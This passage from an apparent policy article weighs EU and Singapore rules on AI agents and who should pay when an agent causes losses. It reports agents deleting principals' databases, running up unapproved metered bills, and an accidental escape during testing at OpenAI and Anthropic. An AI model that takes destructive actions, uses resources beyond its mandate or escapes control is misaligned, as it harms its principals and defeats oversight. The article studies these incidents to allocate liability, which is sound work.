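In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and set the goal, so it was both developer and principal. Even a clear win for California would therefore not settle how to divide the blame between a developer and a customer who sets the goal.

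### Rules in the European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the company that develops a system and the organisation that uses it. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the developer must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require them to approve each step, but it does require that they be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

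A company that uses an agent to forecast sales would probably have no such duties, but it would have them if the agent rejected job applicants. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which power most agents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

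It is less clear whether the Commission can act on incidents that happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial, which an accidental escape hardly resembles. A better argument against applying the exemption is that developers of the most capable models must also reduce systemic risks that arise from development, though this duty may not apply to an experimental model that never goes on the market.

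A formal case could settle the question. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open investigations into both companies as soon as this month.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, divide responsibilities clearly among the people and companies involved, and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. Because the framework is voluntary, organisations face no penalty merely for ignoring it, and Singapore can revise it much faster than the EU can amend a law.

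### Should the principal or the developer bear the loss?

Neither set of rules determines who pays when an agent wastes money or deletes files belonging to its principal. UNCITRAL's model law starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system does, but leaves open any claim against the system's provider.

There are good reasons to make the principal pay. The principal benefits from the work, decides what the agent can reach and knows which files matter. Compensating customers in full would also give them less reason to be careful and make careful customers pay for careless ones. In the earlier example of runaway costs, covering every loss would add $50 to the price of each run. A customer whose runs go wrong a tenth as often would pay the same $50 for protection worth $5.

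But a principal who sets only the goal doesn't control how the developer trained the model or which limits are on by default. Anthropic chose to release the version of Mythos 5 trained without the tasks that rewarded accepting failure, and no customer could have changed that. The developer also sees problems across many customers and can fix them for everyone. Suppose a default spending cap costs $200,000 to build. If a million customers each had to spend five minutes setting up their own, their time would cost $5 million at $60 an hour, and many would forget.

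Economists who study liability often recommend placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In the cases described earlier, more than one party could have done so:

| Loss | What the principal could have done | What another company could have done |
|---|---|---|
| dev112's bill for metered use | Kept the app's key where the agent couldn't read it | OpenAI could have made Codex ask before using a new paid service |
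| Grigorev's course database | Kept a backup that Terraform couldn't delete | Anthropic could have made Claude Code show what "destroy" would remove |
| PocketOS's database | Kept a recent backup on a separate volume | Railway could have delayed deletions through its API, as it now does |

In every case the principal could easily have taken a precaution, so making the developer pay for the whole loss would be hard to justify. But each company could have protected all its customers with one change, and a company that never pays for such losses has less reason to make it. The choice also isn't always between principal and developer, since in the PocketOS case the hosting company had one of the easiest fixes.

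A fair way to divide the cost of overspending could be for the principal to pay up to the limit they set and for the company that offered the limit to pay the rest. If OpenAI had offered dev112's $600 limit as a hard cap, dev112 would have paid $600 of July's bill and OpenAI the remaining $212.47. This would give principals a reason to set caps and companies a reason to make them work. A company could avoid the cost by offering only alerts, but it would have to label them as alerts, and customers could choose a competitor with hard caps.

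Deleted data needs a different rule because no cap limits its value. The EU's revised product liability directive partly provides one, and member states must apply it to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so a consumer who loses private files to a defective program can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so a company in PocketOS's position would need another legal basis for a claim.

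A business that tries to recover a loss caused by an agent usually has to rely on its contract with the developer or the hosting company, and standard terms often limit what a customer can recover. A business that can't negotiate better terms should decide what an agent may access on the assumption that it will bear most of any loss itself.
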